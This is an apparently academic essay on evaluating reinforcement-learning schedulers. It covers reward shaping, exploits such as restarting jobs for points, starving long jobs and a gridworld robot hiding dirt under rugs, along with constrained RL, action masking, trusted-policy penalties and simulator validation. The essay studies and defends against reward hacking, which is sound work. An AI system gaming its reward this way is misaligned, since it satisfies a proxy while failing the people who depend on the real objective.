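When the discounted shaping rewards are added over T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀). If the potential is zero at the end of every run, the total is −φ(s₀), which is fixed before the agent acts. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

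The potential still affects how fast the agent learns. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the best return still obtainable from each state, which nobody knows before training, so designers use an estimate. For a scheduler, the estimate might be the negative of the work left on the busiest machine. A poor estimate can slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

The condition on the end of the run is easy to miss. Hoss and colleagues use a potential based on "spread", which is the latest estimated completion time of any operation minus the average across all operations. Reducing the spread keeps the jobs progressing together, and training with this reward succeeded on the larger problems. But once a schedule is finished, its spread is the makespan minus the average completion time of its operations, which isn't zero and differs between schedules.

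In the three-job shop, the makespan is 16 hours whether job 2 or job 3 goes first, but the final spread is 7.7 hours with job 2 first and 6.2 hours with job 3 first. The paper's formula therefore gives the agent more reward for putting job 3 first, even though jobs then finish a total of six hours late instead of one. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every run would remove this incentive.

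Hoss and colleagues also leave γ out of the formula, assuming it is close to 1. If γ is 0.99, a start earns 1 point and a pause one step later subtracts 0.99, so each restart gains the agent about 0.01 points. That is probably harmless unless the agent can restart jobs thousands of times.

### Why shaping cannot correct a wrong reward

If J(π) is the return of policy π under the original reward, its return with shaping is J(π) − φ(s₀). For any two policies A and B,

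(J(A) − φ(s₀)) − (J(B) − φ(s₀)) = J(A) − J(B).

The theorem therefore implies that shaping preserves the optimal policy even when the original reward is bad. In the earlier example of an eight-hour shift, the policy that never started job 3 earned 4 points, and the policy that started with job 3 earned 2. If the potential is zero at the start and end of the shift, they still earn 4 and 2 after shaping.

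Many agents learn by estimating the value of each action and correcting the estimates as they learn more. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that an agent with shaping makes exactly the same corrections as an agent without it whose initial estimates already include the potential. Shaping is therefore a head start, and if the reward is wrong, the agent may just find the exploit sooner.

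### Limits outside the weighted sum

In a weighted sum, each harm only subtracts from the reward, so the agent will cause it if the other terms gain more. Wang, Harwood and Rodriguez (2024), in *Deep Back-Filling*, train a cluster scheduler on a reward with three equal parts: idle processors, queue length and total waiting time. They write that including waiting time prevents starvation. But they divide the total waiting time by its highest value so far, which caps the penalty, as in the Theta reward described earlier. The penalty therefore discourages starvation but doesn't rule it out.

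Constrained reinforcement learning separates the limit from the reward. The problem becomes

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the average return, J_C is the average of a separately recorded cost, and d is the limit. If the site promises to start every job within twelve hours, the cost could be 1 for each hour that any job waits beyond that.

The usual way to solve this is to combine the two quantities with a price λ, called the Lagrange multiplier:

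L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The training program alternates between two steps. It improves the policy at the current price, then adjusts the price by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the limit is 1 hour of excess waiting a week, the policy causes 5, and η is 0.1. The price rises by 0.4 per round for as long as the excess stays at 5 hours. A fixed weight can be too low forever, whereas this price keeps rising until the policy respects the limit. If no policy can respect it, the price grows without bound and the agent stops caring about anything else.

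A policy can meet the limit and still break the promise badly, because the limit applies to the average. For example, a policy that causes 52 hours of excess waiting in one week and none in the rest of the year averages 1 hour a week. Setting d to zero avoids this, since weeks without excess waiting can't offset a bad one, but training may then find no policy that meets the limit.

A constraint can be easier to choose than a reward weight. A site that has promised to start jobs within twelve hours already knows the limit, but it may not know how many points to deduct for each hour of waiting. *Correlated Proxies* objects that constraints simply move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights, which is true for harms nobody has thought of.

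### The cleaning gridworld

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tested a repair of this kind on a simulated cleaning robot. The robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty, and can carry one unit of dirt at a time to a bin. It can also cover dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts cells with no visible dirt, so covering dirt raises the reading as much as removing it. The true objective counts only the dirt that reaches the bin.

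Osei trained one agent on the sensor reading alone and another with a penalty of 2 points for each rug and for still carrying dirt at the end of the 40-step run. For the second agent, covering dirt with a rug gained 1 point but lost 2.

| | Sensor reading alone | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor reading (highest possible: 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Units of dirt in the bin, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
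| Rugs placed | 2 | 0 |
| Training episodes | 500 | 800 |

Both agents had potential-based shaping, so the first column also shows that shaping doesn't fix a wrong reward.

The penalties may not account for all of the improvement. The penalised agent also trained for longer, and demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, newer data overwrote the demonstrations and the agent's true performance fell back towards that of the unpenalised agent, which suggests that the demonstrations were essential. The experiment also used a single layout and a fixed penalty weight of 2, whereas the full method would adjust the weight during training.

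Osei proves that in this grid

rise in sensor reading = units delivered + cost,

where the cost is the number of rugs plus one if the robot ends the run still carrying dirt. For the penalised agent this gives 3 = 2 + 1. With no rugs, the remaining cost of 1 means that the robot ended the run holding a unit it had never delivered, although Osei describes the policy as free of this behaviour. (The other agent's figures don't quite fit together, because a final reading of 23 implies a rise of 3 and Osei reports 2.)

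Discounting may explain the undelivered unit. The agent earns 1 point as soon as it picks up dirt, but the penalty comes only at the end. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a 2-point penalty 14 steps away counts as 2 × 0.95¹⁴, or 0.98 points. Picking up dirt early and never delivering it therefore still earns a small net reward. A scheduler would have the same problem if the penalty for unfinished jobs came only at the end of a long run.

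The equation also implies that if the simulator enforced a hard limit by blocking any action that would take the cost above K, the units delivered would be at least the rise in the reading minus K in every run. Osei didn't test this version. The proof relies on each unit of dirt having only a few possible outcomes, all known to the designer, and few factories are that simple.

### Penalties compared with hard limits

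Backfilling on supercomputers shows why designers sometimes choose a penalty anyway. EASY, the standard method, uses the running time each user requested to check whether a small job can finish before the reserved job starts. The cluster stops any job that exceeds its request, so a job that passes the check can't delay the reservation.

This certainty leaves capacity unused, because users request more time than they need to keep their jobs from being stopped. EASY will not start a job in a three-hour gap if the user requested six hours, even if the job needs only two.

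In *A Reinforcement Learning Based Backfilling Strategy for HPC Batch Jobs*, Kolker-Hicks, Zhang and Dai (2023) trained an agent to make these choices instead. Nobody knows in advance whether a job will overrun the gap, so they replaced the rule with a large negative reward for any choice that delayed the reserved job. On one supercomputer's log, with the queue in order of arrival, the average slowdown fell from 293 under EASY to 143 with the agent.

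If delaying a reserved job only incurs a penalty, the agent can still take risks that a rule would forbid. Suppose the penalty is 10 points and a choice has a 2% chance of causing a delay. The expected penalty is 0.2 points, so the agent learns to make that choice whenever it gains more than 0.2 points by doing so. Kolker-Hicks and colleagues report average slowdowns but not how often the agent delayed a reserved job. An operator who had promised those start times would need that figure to judge whether any improvement in average slowdown justified the delays.

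### Removing actions

Action masking enforces a hard limit inside the policy, just before the policy converts its scores to probabilities. Suppose three jobs score 2.0, 1.5 and 1.3, and the first needs a machine that has broken down. Without a mask, the policy picks that job 48% of the time. The mask replaces the job's score with a very large negative number, so its probability becomes practically zero and the probabilities of the other two jobs rise to 55% and 45%.

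The job-shop study that preferred a final makespan reward also used masking, in a shop with random job arrivals and machine failures. A model of the shop calculates which choices are possible at each step, and when a machine fails, the simulator blocks new work on it until it is repaired. For comparison, the study also trained an agent without the mask on a shop with 15 jobs and 15 machines. The masked agent's reward rose steadily, while the unmasked agent's fluctuated and ended lower. Some of that gap probably arose because the simulator substituted a random valid choice whenever the unmasked agent chose an impossible one.

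A mask doesn't make the agent choose better among the remaining actions. In shops with machine failures, the masked policy had the shortest makespan on average over all problem sizes. On problems with 100 jobs and 20 machines, however, the "shortest next operation" rule averaged 6,268 time steps and the masked policy 6,297.

Masking also can't correct the objective, because a policy can make only feasible choices and still never start job 3. To prevent that, the mask must also enforce the twelve-hour promise, which requires looking ahead. In the earlier example with two five-hour jobs, it must block short jobs from hour 7 onward, because waiting until hour 12 would be too late. Sometimes no choice keeps the promise. If four five-hour jobs arrive together at a single machine, for example, the last can't start before hour 15. The designers therefore have to decide beforehand what the scheduler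 should do when the mask would block every choice.

A stricter option is to let the agent choose only among known dispatching rules, as Tang et al. and Lassoued et al. do. If none of the rules pauses jobs or splits batches, the agent can't learn those exploits. But it can still starve a long job by always choosing "shortest next operation". Removing actions can even cause starvation, as may have happened with the modified Decima, which couldn't reserve processors for large jobs.

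### Staying close to a trusted policy

The repairs so far require somebody to know what the exploit is or which harm to limit. Another approach is to penalise the agent for behaving very differently from a trusted policy, on the grounds that the reward was probably sensible for familiar behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan develop this idea in *Correlated Proxies*, using the χ² measure from the section on detection. Their agent maximises

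proxy return − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²).

Here r is again the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy over the trusted policy's decisions. The penalty grows as the correlation weakens. This λ is a fixed weight, not a Lagrange multiplier.

Suppose r is 0.8, σ is 1, and the trusted policy has a long queue in 10% of its steps. If a new policy has one in 20% of its steps, χ² is 0.1²/0.1 + 0.1²/0.9, or 0.11, and the penalty is 0.2. If the trusted policy has a long queue in only 0.1% of steps and the new one in 10.1%, the increase is also 10 percentage points, but the penalty is about 1.9. The penalty is therefore much larger for entering situations that the trusted policy nearly always avoids than for spending more time in ones it often enters.

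The table shows the true reward in three of the experiments, none of which involved scheduling. Higher is better, and each figure is the median of five training runs.

| Training | Traffic, thousands | Pandemic | Insulin, thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with penalty for different action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
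| Proxy, with penalty for different situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone was disastrous in all three tasks. Policies kept close to the trusted policy in both the situations they reached and the actions they took always beat it. Limiting only the differences in action probabilities gave no improvement in the pandemic and insulin tasks. This fits the earlier insulin example and a theorem in the same work that such a limit can't in general guarantee an improvement.

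Caution can also limit improvement. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the method achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward gave, but in the pandemic task it achieved only about 11%. These results are for the best penalty size tried, and identifying that size requires the true reward, which designers often can't measure.

The method requires that the reward track the true objective over the trusted policy's behaviour, and that the trusted policy at least occasionally do everything the new policy might need to do. A dispatching rule fails the second condition because it always makes the same choice in the same situation, so if the new policy makes any other choice there, χ² becomes infinite. For their trusted policies, Laidlaw and colleagues mostly used networks trained to imitate existing controllers, such as a standard model of human driving. For a small gridworld,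 they took a good policy and made 10% of its actions random.

A scheduler's designers could do the same in simulation by having the current controller occasionally choose at random. They would also need to check that the reward still tracks the true objective for those random choices.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst true reward that would still have correlation r with the proxy. For a proxy gain of g standard deviations, this guarantees a true gain of at least

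rg − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

In the earlier example with r = 0.8, g = 0.9 and χ² = 1, the guaranteed gain rises from about 0.38 to 0.46. With χ² = 4, it is still negative. The new method had higher worst-case reward than the original in five test environments, but it also provides no guarantee where the trusted policy never goes.

### Testing again after every repair

Fixing one exploit can create another. Suppose the designers try to stop a policy from starving long jobs by requiring every job to start within twelve hours. If the simulator allows pauses, the policy can start a long job at hour 11, pause it a minute later and return to the short ones. Every job now starts within the limit, but the long job still doesn't get done. The tester would catch this by checking tardiness or the age of unfinished jobs, but not by repeating only the test that the old policy failed.

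Before retraining, the tester scores the saved schedules with the new reward, which takes little compute. Schedules that exploited the old loophole should now rank below those that didn't. In the four-checkpoint example, checkpoint 4 should score lower than checkpoint 2. If it doesn't, the new reward isn't worth training on.

After retraining, the tester repeats all the tests, including those for stability, because any change to the reward or the actions produces a different policy. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, changing only the reward made the policy worse on open benchmarks. The tester again needs to train with several seeds.

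The test problems also have to be new. Kolker-Hicks and colleagues trained agents on sequences of 256 jobs, tested them on unseen sequences of 1,024, and then tried each agent on logs it had not trained on. An agent trained on one synthetic log had an average slowdown of 120 on that log, compared with 163 for EASY with perfect knowledge of running times. On another synthetic log, the agent had a slowdown of 234, compared with 193 for EASY. A tester who used only the training log would have concluded that the agent was better than EASY.

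Repeated repairs also give a bad policy more chances to pass by luck. If the designers submit ten faulty versions and each has a 5% chance of passing the tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The tester can reduce this risk by keeping one set of problems unused until the designers have finished, then testing the final version on it once. If that version fails, the next one needs another unused set.

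## What a simulator leaves out of the real site

A scheduler that passes on an unused set of problems has still run only in the simulator that generated them. Every simulator leaves things out, and the tester needs to know which omissions could change the verdict. Let sim(A) be the simulated tardiness of scheduler A, site(A) its tardiness at the site, and e(A) the difference between them. For two schedulers A and B,

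site(A) − site(B) = [sim(A) − sim(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)].

If an omission makes both schedulers' real results six hours a week worse than simulated, the errors cancel and the ranking stays the same. If it makes the learned scheduler ten hours worse and the present controller two, the learned scheduler's simulated lead of five hours becomes a deficit of three. Uneven errors are likely because training fits the learned scheduler to the simulator, while the present controller usually isn't fitted to it.

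### Wrong durations and failure rates

Random errors in the recorded durations mostly add noise, since they affect whichever job is running. If every recorded duration is 5% too short, both schedulers usually perform worse than in simulation, and on a busy site the extra work may turn a steady backlog into a growing one.

Rankings are more likely to reverse when the old scheduler's choices have distorted the records. Suppose an easy job takes 2 hours on a new machine and 3 on an old one, and a hard job takes 5 and 7. The planners send most hard jobs to the new machine, so four-fifths of its jobs are hard and four-fifths of the old machine's jobs are easy. The recorded averages are then 4.4 hours on the new machine and 3.8 on the old one. A simulator that uses these averages makes the old machine look faster, and training favours a policy that sends it more jobs, although the new machine is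 faster for both kinds of job.

The difficulty of a job affects both the planners' choice of machine and the time the job takes. Statisticians call this confounding, and more records won't correct the resulting error. The tester can estimate durations separately for easy and hard jobs if the records include difficulty, but not if the planners judged it by looking at the part and didn't record it.

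Failure rates can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a machine breaks down once in every 100 hours of running. The present controller runs it half the time, so the log records a breakdown every 200 hours, and the simulator uses that rate. If a learned scheduler ran the machine 90% of the time, the machine would break down about every 111 hours at the site, but still only every 200 hours in the simulator. The simulator would undercount breakdowns for the learned scheduler but not for the present controller, so a comparison between them would be biased towards the learned scheduler.

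### Missing constraints in models of chip plants

Missing constraints are more dangerous than random errors because training can favour schedules that break them. Suppose a simulator treats four machines as identical, but at the site only one of them can make product X. A scheduler that fills that machine with other work would leave product X waiting at the site, but in simulation it looks more efficient than a rule that keeps the machine free for product X.

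In *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs*, Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues (2025) compared two open-source models of chip plants with a real industry dataset, running all three in the same simulation software. One model, Minifab, represents a small teaching-sized plant, and the other, SMT2020, represents a full-sized one.

SMT2020 includes breakdowns, maintenance, transport times, tool changes and urgent orders, but it treats all machines in a group as interchangeable. In the industry data, some machines in a group can't do certain operations, and others do them at different speeds. Complicated rules also limit which products can share a batch, and the mix of products changes over time.

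The table compares two learning methods with the best dispatching rules available for each model. PPO adjusts the policy many times during a simulated run. Evolution strategies make random changes to the policy's weights, simulate several weeks with each version, and move the weights toward those of the best versions.

| | Minifab | SMT2020 | Industry data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 5 | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
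| Products | 3 | 10 | Over 100 |
| Clear improvement with PPO | Yes | No | No |
| Cut in tardiness with evolution strategies | 10% or more | 10% or more | Up to 4% |
| Gain in throughput with evolution strategies | Under 10% | Under 10% | Up to 1% |

Stöckermann and colleagues suggest that PPO failed on the larger models because the consequences of a decision come too late. PPO's reward depended on tardiness and output over the previous 24 hours. In Minifab, a batch of wafers leaves the plant within a few days, but in a realistic plant it takes many weeks, so the reward after a decision mostly reflects other decisions. Evolution strategies avoid this problem by scoring only the whole run. PPO might have done better with more computing power, since the larger models produced too much data for it to learn from complete runs.

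Missing constraints explain only part of the drop to 4%. In the industry data, experts had tuned a separate combination of rules for each group of machines, and Stöckermann and colleagues describe these as the hardest rules to beat. The learned policy also controlled only some bottleneck machines there, whereas on the simpler models it did best when it controlled every machine. All the results, including those for the industry data, come from simulation.

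A simple model can also rank ordinary rules incorrectly. The table below shows total tardiness in the two open-source models, scaled so that the worst rule in each scores 100. Critical ratio divides the time left before a job's due date by the time the job still needs, and picks the job with the lowest result.

| Rule | Minifab | SMT2020 |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 100.0 | 3.2 |
| Critical ratio | 68.2 | 2.4 |
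| Earliest due date | 73.5 | 25.3 |
| Shortest remaining processing time | 61.5 | 87.8 |
| Shortest next operation | 87.1 | 100.0 |

The best rule in Minifab is one of the two worst in SMT2020, and the worst rule in Minifab is nearly the best in SMT2020. A tester who chose the baseline in Minifab would therefore have compared the learned scheduler with a very weak rule in SMT2020. The table doesn't isolate the effect of any single omission, because the two models represent different plants and the rules in SMT2020 only break ties that remain after urgent jobs and tool changes are considered.

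Changes in the product mix can also reduce a policy's advantage over the existing rules. Stöckermann and colleagues found this when they trained a policy on two mixes from the industry data and tested it on others. On each measure, the policy did slightly worse than the rules for at least one mix.

### Late and contradictory data

A simulator usually gives the scheduler complete and current information about the shop. At a real site, a sensor may show a job standing beside a machine while the planning system still has it on a quality hold. Hoss and Klarmann propose a software layer between the scheduler and the site. This layer offers the scheduler only jobs that both sources show as available, and it cancels a decision if new data invalidate it before the site carries it out.

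The test of the layer simulated a single machine. Jobs took 3 to 8 time units, and 0.85 units passed between the snapshot of the shop and the moment the site committed to the decision. Random faults made some jobs temporarily unavailable. The test ran two fixed rules, earliest due date and shortest processing time, 50 times each in every condition.

The table shows mean tardiness, weighted by job priority. The third column, calculated from the lag ranges, gives the chance that news of a fault arrives before the site commits, if the fault occurs just as the scheduler takes its snapshot.

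| Lag | Range, in time units | News arrives in time | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.3 | 100% | 12.11 | 1.08 |
| Medium | 0.1 to 1.5 | 54% | 11.21 | 6.43 |
| High | 0.5 to 3.0 | 14% | 13.69 | 13.07 |

At low lag, cancelling invalid decisions removed over 90% of the tardiness. At high lag, the site had usually committed to a decision before the news arrived, so little was left to cancel. The remaining difference of 0.62 could be chance, since the margin of error at medium lag was 1.55 without the layer and 0.88 with it.

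Throughput hardly changed, but it was not very informative here. A job arrived every 8 time units on average and needed 5.5 units of work, so the machine had time to finish nearly every job in either case.

The experiment contained no learned policy and no real site, so its numbers don't predict how much a factory would gain. It does show that the harm from a lag depends on how long the next job takes to start. A one-minute lag is harmless if the crew takes five minutes to fetch the next job, but serious if the machine starts within seconds. A tester therefore has to measure both the lag and the time before the next job starts at the site.

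Late data can reverse the ranking of two schedulers if one depends more on fresh information. A first-in, first-out rule uses the order of arrival, which doesn't change, while a learned policy may rely on queue lengths that change every minute. In the stress tests by Khilji and colleagues, Decima lost to a simple baseline at one lag setting and beat it at another.

### People who override the schedule

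Hoss and Klarmann's simulation also included human overrides, which occurred at random with a probability of 7%. Random overrides add noise to every scheduler's results. Real planners override decisions for a reason, so they may improve one scheduler's decisions much more than another's.

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario*, Kröger, Buschermöhle and colleagues (2026) modelled a line that coats metal parts in four colours. Changing colour means cleaning the spray booth. Across a range of workloads, a PPO scheduler averaged 32 time units of set-up per product, compared with 83 for the earliest-due-date rule and 67 for a rule that always picked the shortest set-up. It also left slightly fewer products unfinished than either rule.

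The comparison is unfair to the fixed rules in one respect, because it leaves out the human controllers who work with them. For example, blue parts need a further treatment at a single station. If that station breaks down, a fixed rule keeps sending blue parts through the booths until none are left in the buffer, but a human controller would stop sending them. Kröger and colleagues therefore say the learned scheduler has to be compared with rules and people working together, which is how factories run now.

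Suppose a rule produces 60 hours of tardiness on its own and 40 when planners correct it, while the learned scheduler produces 45 on its own. In a simulator without people, the learned scheduler produces 15 fewer hours of tardiness than the rule, but at the site it might produce 5 more. The planners could also improve the learned schedule, or make it worse because they don't understand the reasons for its choices, so their corrections to the old rule are a poor guide to how they would treat the new scheduler.

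A tester can build a rough model of the planners from past overrides if the site recorded them. Hoss and Klarmann recommend storing, for each decision, the job the scheduler chose, the planning system's response, what happened on the shop floor, and any human intervention. If a site stores only the job that ran, the planner's corrections look like the scheduler's own choices.

### Effects of the schedule on the site

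Most simulators treat travel times and new orders as independent of the schedule. Suppose a simulator allows 4 minutes for every forklift trip, but on the real site each other moving forklift adds a minute. Trips then take 5 minutes under a schedule that keeps two forklifts moving at once, and 11 minutes under one that keeps eight moving. If each job takes one trip and the busier schedule was 3 minutes faster per job in the simulator, it would be 3 minutes slower per job on the site. Adding the same fixed delay to both schedules in the simulator would not reveal this, because the congestion depends on the schedule.

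A schedule can also change how much work arrives. On a computing cluster, people often wait for one result before they submit the next job. In *On Simulation and Design of Parallel-Systems Schedulers*, Shmueli and Feitelson replaced the usual replay of a job log with simulated users. A simulated user tends to submit another job within twenty minutes of a quick result, but is more likely to take a long break after a slow one. In their model, waiting an hour instead of getting an immediate result lowers the chance of continuing by about 60 percentage points.

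They used the simulated users to compare EASY, the backfilling method described earlier, with CREASY, which gives extra priority to short jobs that have not waited long. The table shows the results with 250 users.

| Measure | EASY | CREASY |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed per hour | 47 | 71 |
| Processors in use | 57% | 85% |
| Mean slowdown | 71 | 24 |
| Mean time from submission to result | 78 minutes | 99 minutes |

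A replay would have submitted the same jobs at the same times to both schedulers, so it could not have shown the 50% increase in completed jobs. A tester who looked only at the mean time to a result would have preferred EASY. CREASY has a higher mean because long jobs take 81% longer to return, although short jobs return 83% sooner.

The size of the increase depends on how users are modeled. Shmueli and Feitelson based their user model on five job logs in which longer waits tended to come before longer breaks. But people may submit a long job because they are about to go to lunch, and they would have taken that break anyway. If that is common, a faster scheduler would lead users to submit less extra work than it does in the simulation.

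Leaving out the reaction altogether can also cause large errors. Shmueli and Feitelson report in *Using Site-Level Modeling to Evaluate the Performance of Parallel System Schedulers* that simulations without this feedback can mispredict performance by hundreds of per cent.

### Construction sites

Construction sites have all these gaps, and the site also changes as the work proceeds. In *Intelligent Control of Construction Manufacturing Processes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Flood and Flood discuss an agent that other researchers had trained to direct dump trucks to one of two excavators. The agent did better than hand-designed rules in simulation, but it would have to be redeveloped for a different site layout or set of equipment, which Flood and Flood call a significant burden on planning.

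The layout may also change during a project. If a new haul road makes the second excavator the nearer one, an agent trained on the old layout may keep sending trucks to the first, while a rule that sends each truck to the excavator with the shortest expected trip adapts as soon as somebody updates the distances. An agent that had outperformed the rule could suddenly do worse than it. Flood and Flood chose to study a factory for concrete components instead, partly because an agent there stays useful until the factory changes.

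A simulator with the right number of bad-weather days can still rank schedules wrongly if those days don't cluster as they do on the real site. Suppose wind stops the cranes on 20% of days. If the simulator draws each day independently, the chance that a given day starts a run of five windy days is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. If a windy day has a 60% chance of being followed by another, the chance is 0.2 × 0.6⁴, or 2.6%, about 80 times higher. A schedule with no slack may therefore look best in a simulator that scatters windy days but do badly when the real site has a windy week.

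*Automated assembly sequence planning and scheduling in precast building projects* (Agrawal, Zou and colleagues, 2025) includes weather in the training of an agent that plans the assembly of concrete walls. Each training run drew wind, rain and temperature from a forecast for Auckland, and high wind affected the lifting. The agent appears to receive the same weather values that the run then used, which would give it a perfect forecast. A scheduler at a real site would have to plan with forecasts that are sometimes wrong.

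The same study suggests how crew shortages could reverse the ranking of two schedules. The project has two cranes, and a large wall needs six workers while a small one needs four. With twelve workers, one schedule might lift two large walls at a time, and another might pair each large wall with a small one. If two workers are absent, the first schedule can use only one crane, but the second can still use both. In a simulator with a full crew every day, the second schedule's score doesn't reflect this advantage.

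For tunnels, the main uncertainty is the rock. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for tunnel excavation schedule*, scheduled excavation for a six-kilometre tunnel project in Korea, where crews advance 2.55 metres a day in very good ground and 1.28 in very poor ground. Every 100 days, the agent picks one of five rules for allocating equipment. Its schedule took 1,144.5 days, 16 days (1.4%) less than the best single rule's.

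That lead is small compared with the uncertainty in the ground. At the rates given for unlimited equipment, digging a metre takes 0.56 days in poor ground and 0.78 in very poor ground, so if 72 metres expected to be poor turned out to be very poor, work at that tunnel face would take about 16 days longer. The delay affects the ranking only if it sets one schedule back more than another, for example because that schedule has less spare time at that face.

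Another weakness of the learned schedule is that Yang and colleagues trained the agent on a single representative set of ground conditions. The agent looks up its choice in a table indexed by the positions of the tunnel faces, to the nearest metre. If the rock is slightly worse than expected, the faces will be at positions that training may never have reached, where the table will have no useful entry but a fixed rule will still work.

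Some constraints are also hard to find because nobody writes them down. *Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Category Construction Relationship with Reasoning and Sequence Planning* (Singh and Heish, 2026) notes that site staff handle many requirements through informal coordination, and that these never appear in the formal schedule. Typical examples are safety clearances, inspections and the order in which trades enter a room. If the simulator includes only the schedule, a learned policy can book two trades into the same room at the same time.

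The studies in the table below report encouraging results, but none of them checked simulated progress against records from a site.

| Study | Real information used | What the researchers assumed | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Layout of a tunnel project | One set of ground conditions | Five fixed rules |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Weather forecast, wind limits for cranes, cost rates | A hypothetical building with 34 walls, including their weights and installation times | Another learning method |
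| Flood and Flood | None for the factory's timings | A conceptual factory | A simple rule and random choice |
| Cao and colleagues | None for the rates and costs | All rates and costs | Random choice |

*Reinforcement Learning for Smart Mobile Factory Operation in Linear Infrastructure Projects* (Cao, Čustović and colleagues, 2024), the last study, simulates a factory that moves along a road or railway as construction advances. In the simulation, the site always assembles five parts a day and moving the factory always takes three days, values that Cao and colleagues describe as illustrative. Beating random choice in such a model shows that the agent learned something, but not whether a contractor should use it.

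In Agrawal and colleagues' model, every wall has the same distribution of installation times, so changing the order of the walls couldn't shorten the project much. The learned schedules mainly reduced violations of preferences such as placing heavy walls first. Agrawal and colleagues say the method still needs validation on data from a real project.

Such data are scarce because, as Flood and Flood point out, builders rarely do the same work twice, so nobody can compare two schedules on the same real project. Builders could still check parts of a simulator, such as how often wind stops the cranes or how long each type of wall takes to install.

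### Checking a simulator against past records

Validation can start with an exact replay of a past month. The tester gives the simulator the jobs present at the start, along with the recorded arrivals, durations, breakdowns and dispatching decisions. Nothing is randomly generated, so the simulated completion times should match the recorded ones. If a job starts two hours earlier in the simulator than it did at the site, the tester looks for what the real job was waiting for. It might have been an inspector or a pallet, which the simulator didn't include.

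The tester then lets a copy of the current controller make the decisions, while the simulator randomly generates its own durations and breakdowns. Individual jobs will no longer match the record, so the tester simulates the month several hundred times and checks whether the recorded month looks like a typical simulated one.

This check has to compare distributions, because averages can hide large errors. Suppose nine jobs in ten at the site wait one hour and the tenth waits 31 hours. The average wait is 4 hours, the same as in a simulator where every job waits exactly 4 hours. If the site has promised to start every job within twelve hours, the simulator will show no late jobs, even though one in ten is late at the real site. The tester also needs to compare how long bad periods last and how often problems coincide, since the windy-days example would pass a check that looked only at single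 days.

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) gives a strict definition of a correct simulator. Roughly, a simulator is correct if, for every starting situation and every sequence of actions, it produces the same distribution of outcomes as the real process. It doesn't have to predict what will happen on a particular day.

A simulator with many adjustable settings can match almost any month used to calibrate it, so the tester calibrates it on one period, such as January to June, and tests it on another, such as July to September, without changing the settings. Whole months are better than randomly chosen days because each day's queue depends on the previous day's. If the tester then adjusts the simulator, it needs a new test period, just as a repaired scheduler needs new test problems.

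Even accurate records reflect how the site was run when they were made. Feitelson's *Resampling with Feedback* gives the example of a cluster that limits jobs to four hours. Its users split long jobs into short ones, so the log contains fewer long jobs than they would submit without the limit. Zakay and Feitelson's *Preserving User Behavior Characteristics in Trace-Based Simulation of Parallel Job Scheduling* argues that replaying a log preserves the exact submission times at the expense of more important features of the workload. In reality, a user waiting for a result would submit the next job later if that result came later.

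A log is also only one sample of what might have happened. Feitelson recommends splitting it into one stream of jobs per user and combining random selections of these streams into new workloads. The simulated users then adjust when they submit jobs according to how quickly they get results. A factory could do something similar with each customer's orders.

It is hard to predict which details will matter. For example, users request more time than their jobs need, but simulations of clusters often assumed accurate estimates of running times. Feitelson describes how the overestimates leave gaps in the planned schedule. Short jobs fill these gaps, which improves the average time to a result enough to influence which scheduler looks better.

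The user-aware scheduler also depends on a daily cycle. It postpones long jobs, which then run at night when few people submit work. In a simulation with equally busy nights, the postponed jobs compete with the short ones, and the scheduler seems to offer no benefit.

Some settings will remain uncertain after calibration, and the tester can vary them to see whether this changes which scheduler does better. Suppose the site has recorded only twelve breakdowns of a machine, with an average repair time of 4 hours. If repair times follow an exponential distribution, the true average could be from about 2.4 to 7.7 hours. The tester runs both schedulers at several values in this range, using the same seeds. If the learned scheduler does better at 2.4 hours and worse at 7.7, the site needs more repair data to tell which scheduler is better.

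The tester should also vary several settings at once. Longer repairs or slower deliveries alone may not change the ranking, but the two together may reverse it.

### Situations that only the new scheduler reaches

A simulator can pass every one of these checks and still be wrong about the learned scheduler, because all the records were made under the old scheduler. Suppose the paint shop's queue never exceeded 12 jobs in those records, and the learned scheduler lets it reach 40. At the real site, the extra jobs might block an aisle, or staff might start storing parts outdoors, but in the simulator the jobs only wait in the queue.

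Cornish and colleagues show that this limit is general. Without further assumptions, even unlimited records can't establish what would happen under a sequence of actions that the site did not always take. The usual assumption is that the records include everything that influenced a choice and could also have affected its outcome. This assumption fails in the earlier example of the planners and the hard jobs.

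Records can still prove a simulator wrong. Suppose a foreman ran rush jobs first on 70% of days, and overtime on those days averaged 2 hours. Overtime can't be less than 0 or more than 8 hours a day. If the foreman had run rush jobs first every day, average overtime would have been at least

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4 hours

and at most

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 hours.

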